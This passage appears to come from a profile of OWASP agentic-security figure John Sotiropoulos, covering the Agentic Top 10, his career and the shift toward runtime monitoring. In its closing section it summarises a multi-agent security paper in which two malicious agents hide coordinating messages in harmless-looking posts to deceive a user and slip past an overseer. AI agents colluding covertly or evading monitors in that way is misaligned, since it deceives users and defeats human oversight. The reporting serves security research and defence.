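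In the post released with the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that publications from Microsoft and NVIDIA cite the ASI's guides, and that GoDaddy had put the group's proposal for naming agents into production. Both claims concern work the group did before the Top 10. The post also called the initiative "the foundation the AI security community stands on", which a handful of citations and one deployment cannot establish.

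*Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, made a more modest case for the list. It recommended the list as a shared vocabulary and a set of categories that teams can use to check a proposed agent early on. Sotiropoulos and Wilson wanted companies to use the 2023 list in a similar way.

### From Kainos to Deep Cyber

Sotiropoulos's public job title changed around the turn of 2026. OWASP (2025) still called him Head of AI Security at Kainos in a press release dated 10 December. In his January 2026 slides he appears as a practitioner at DeepCyber.AI, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project lists him in his biography as the founder of Deep Cyber Ltd. He may have set up the company or given notice earlier, since press releases and speaker pages often carry old titles. Neither he nor Kainos appears to have publicly explained the move.

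In 2025, the biography in SC Media's *Agentic Security Risks* described Sotiropoulos as working at Kainos, where he helped to safeguard "national-scale projects in government, healthcare, and finance". OWASP's biography now describes him as the founder of Deep Cyber, doing much the same work in the same three sectors. Neither biography names a client, so it is hard to tell how much of this work he did at Deep Cyber.

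An outside record confirms his award. *Personal Excellence Awards* (2025), from BCS, the British professional body for IT, lists him as highly commended for Security Professional of the Year, with Kainos as his employer. The winner was Ikenna Umeh of BT.

He is also founder and chair of the "new AI Cyber UK Network", according to the SC Media biography. In *AI Security* (2025), a guest article for the trade association techUK, he argued that security teams need trusted groups in which to compare experience, because guidelines and vendors' claims arrive faster than anyone can assess them. He invited readers to an event on 25 June 2025 that he hoped would be a first step towards such a network. Kainos hosted it at its London office, with panellists from DSIT, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the company's *Securing AI in Action* (2025).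 It is unclear what the network has done since.

### Runtime monitoring and the Agentic Research Council

By June 2026 Sotiropoulos was arguing that defenders should shift their attention from governing how developers build a system to monitoring and controlling its AI agents while they run. His reason, he told Poireault (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*, was that agents act at machine speed and shorten the time an attacker needs to exploit a weakness. He also argued that incident response and red teaming would have to change.

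At the OWASP summit that month, Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel urged security teams to plan for compromised agents, since no one has a reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Fogel said teams should contain those agents at machine speed, with live monitoring and automatic stops.

Microsoft gives equal weight to development, where a company sets an agent's purpose and permissions, and to operation. Sotiropoulos had recommended security across the whole lifecycle in his January slides. The slides also mention that an addendum to the UK guidance, covering agents, was in progress. His June argument is best read as a change of emphasis. Monitoring cannot make up for a badly designed agent that can delete a database in one step.

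He gave the interview to announce the Agentic Research Council, which the ASI launched at the summit on 4 June. Until then, he said, the ASI had focused on security managers and developers, and its exchanges with researchers had been ad hoc. The council is meant to keep a public list of research topics, convene working groups, sponsor PhD work and turn findings into guidance and tools. At the time of the interview, its members had not yet agreed on how they would work.

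Its first topic is the security of systems in which several agents interact. Poireault reported that the ASI had published a paper on this on 29 April, but that is the date of a revised version. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in May 2025. It is also a wider collaboration than Poireault's report suggests. The revised version has 24 authors, and Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford led the project. Only Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give the ASI as an affiliation, and none of them is credited with major contributions. Sotiropoulos's other listed affiliation is Deep Cyber.

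The central claim is that security in such systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Agents may hold private information, influence each other through shared data, and pass on a fault or a malicious instruction. A company that tests each agent separately can therefore miss the danger.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate this with two malicious agents that post on a message board they share with a human user. Their posts look harmless to an overseer but contain hidden messages that the agents use to coordinate and deceive the user. Even someone who reads every post may not be able to tell this from normal conversation.

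This is a serious problem for the runtime monitoring that Sotiropoulos favours. Monitoring can catch an agent that uses the wrong tool or contacts a stranger, but it may miss collusion that looks like ordinary work. The paper proposes combining continuous monitoring with security constraints from the outset, threat modelling at the design stage and adversarial tests in a sandbox before deployment. It leaves some problems open, including how to contain a failing group of agents and how to establish which one was responsible.

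Schroeder de Witt and colleagues chose to study threats that such systems make possible but few people have yet observed, so their paper contains little about how common these attacks are. The Top 10 has the same weakness in its entries on communication between agents and cascading failures, so the council could help most by producing tests or incident data on them.

OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on 10 November 2026. It covers single agents and groups of agents, from design to runtime protection. The next OWASP summit on agent security in London is due on 9 December.
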